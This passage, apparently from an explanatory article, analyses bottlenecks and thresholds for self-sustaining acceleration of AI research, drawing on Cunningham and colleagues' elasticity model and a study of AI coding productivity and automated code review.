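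where c is the cost of one unit of work on a task. Suppose that machines take a third of the budget and people take two thirds. The human tasks then also account for two thirds of the sum. If the machines became infinitely productive, their third would vanish, and progress would speed up by a factor of

1 / (2/3)² = 2.25

This is the product of two gains of 1.5. One comes from no longer waiting for the machine tasks. The other comes from spending the whole budget, rather than two thirds of it, on people, which pays for 1.5 times as much human work. If the laboratory couldn't hire additional suitable people, the limit would be 1.5.

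The limit rises quickly if AI also takes over tasks that people now do.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 36 |
| 90% | 225 |

All these figures assume infinitely productive machines, so real gains would be smaller. But they show why a large improvement in one skill can matter less than a modest ability to do many more tasks. Research involves more than coding, so an AI that writes 80% of the code hasn't taken over 80% of the research tasks.

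The model also assumes that every machine can be improved, including microscopes and the computers that run experiments. If AI could perform only half of the machine tasks in the example, infinite productivity at those tasks would speed up progress just 1.44 times. The limits are therefore tighter in drug development than in pure mathematics. AI research probably falls between the two, because its experiments run on computers but still take time and money.

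### When progress would feed on itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is when AI's contribution to AI research would make progress keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Better models can help researchers find more efficient training methods, which produce better models. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better methods) > 1

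Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the resources spent on research had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at about 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

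Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that interval, the average gain per point was

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because the fourfold gain is a self-reported figure that is very likely overstated. A gain in people's productivity also raises total research effort by a smaller amount, since research needs computing power as well as people.

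However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If researchers had become only 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain had come over the next eight, the recent gain would be 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

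They identify three kinds of limit that could stop it:

- **Human work.** People may still have to do the parts of research that AI does badly, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing.
- **Computing power.** About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it have been inconclusive.
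- **Data.** Some apparent progress in methods may really come from better training data, which could become harder to obtain.

Of poor judgement, scarce computing power and scarce data, only poor judgement is clearly a missing capability. Computing power would still be scarce if AI had excellent judgement, although better judgement might reduce the number of experiments needed. A shortage of data can prevent a model from acquiring a capability.

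The limit can also move during the research. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so the same computing power does 1.8 times as much training. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", and it ends unless AI starts to improve the other part too.

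They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could get much better at optimising code without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Faster progress inside AI companies would then bring few benefits elsewhere, at least at first.

### Whether the limits will ease

The opposing view is that many of these limits are temporary, because people reorganise their work and models take over checking code as well as writing it. One study taking this view compares AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms changed their procedures and trained their staff. In the study's data, developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they adopted AI and 1.99 times after nine months, so an experiment lasting a few weeks would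 have missed most of the gain.

Automated review also caused no obvious harm at the company. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If AI can review code well enough, the shortage of human reviewers matters much less.

Research judgement may be improving too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with those of its models. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. METR later estimated, with uncertainty, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the earlier lack of a sustained doubling may not have lasted.

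This is good evidence that people and companies can work around a bottleneck, but the evidence on automated review is weaker than it looks. Whether a change was later undone is a crude measure of whether it was faulty, and He and colleagues had no data on security flaws, service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain. AI had been writing most of the company's code for only a few months, and such problems can take longer than that to appear.

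The gains were also much smaller in old code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But if AI helps least in programs with years of undocumented history, code that no person has read could eventually present the same problem. Developers who have to change it later may need more time to understand it than it took to write.
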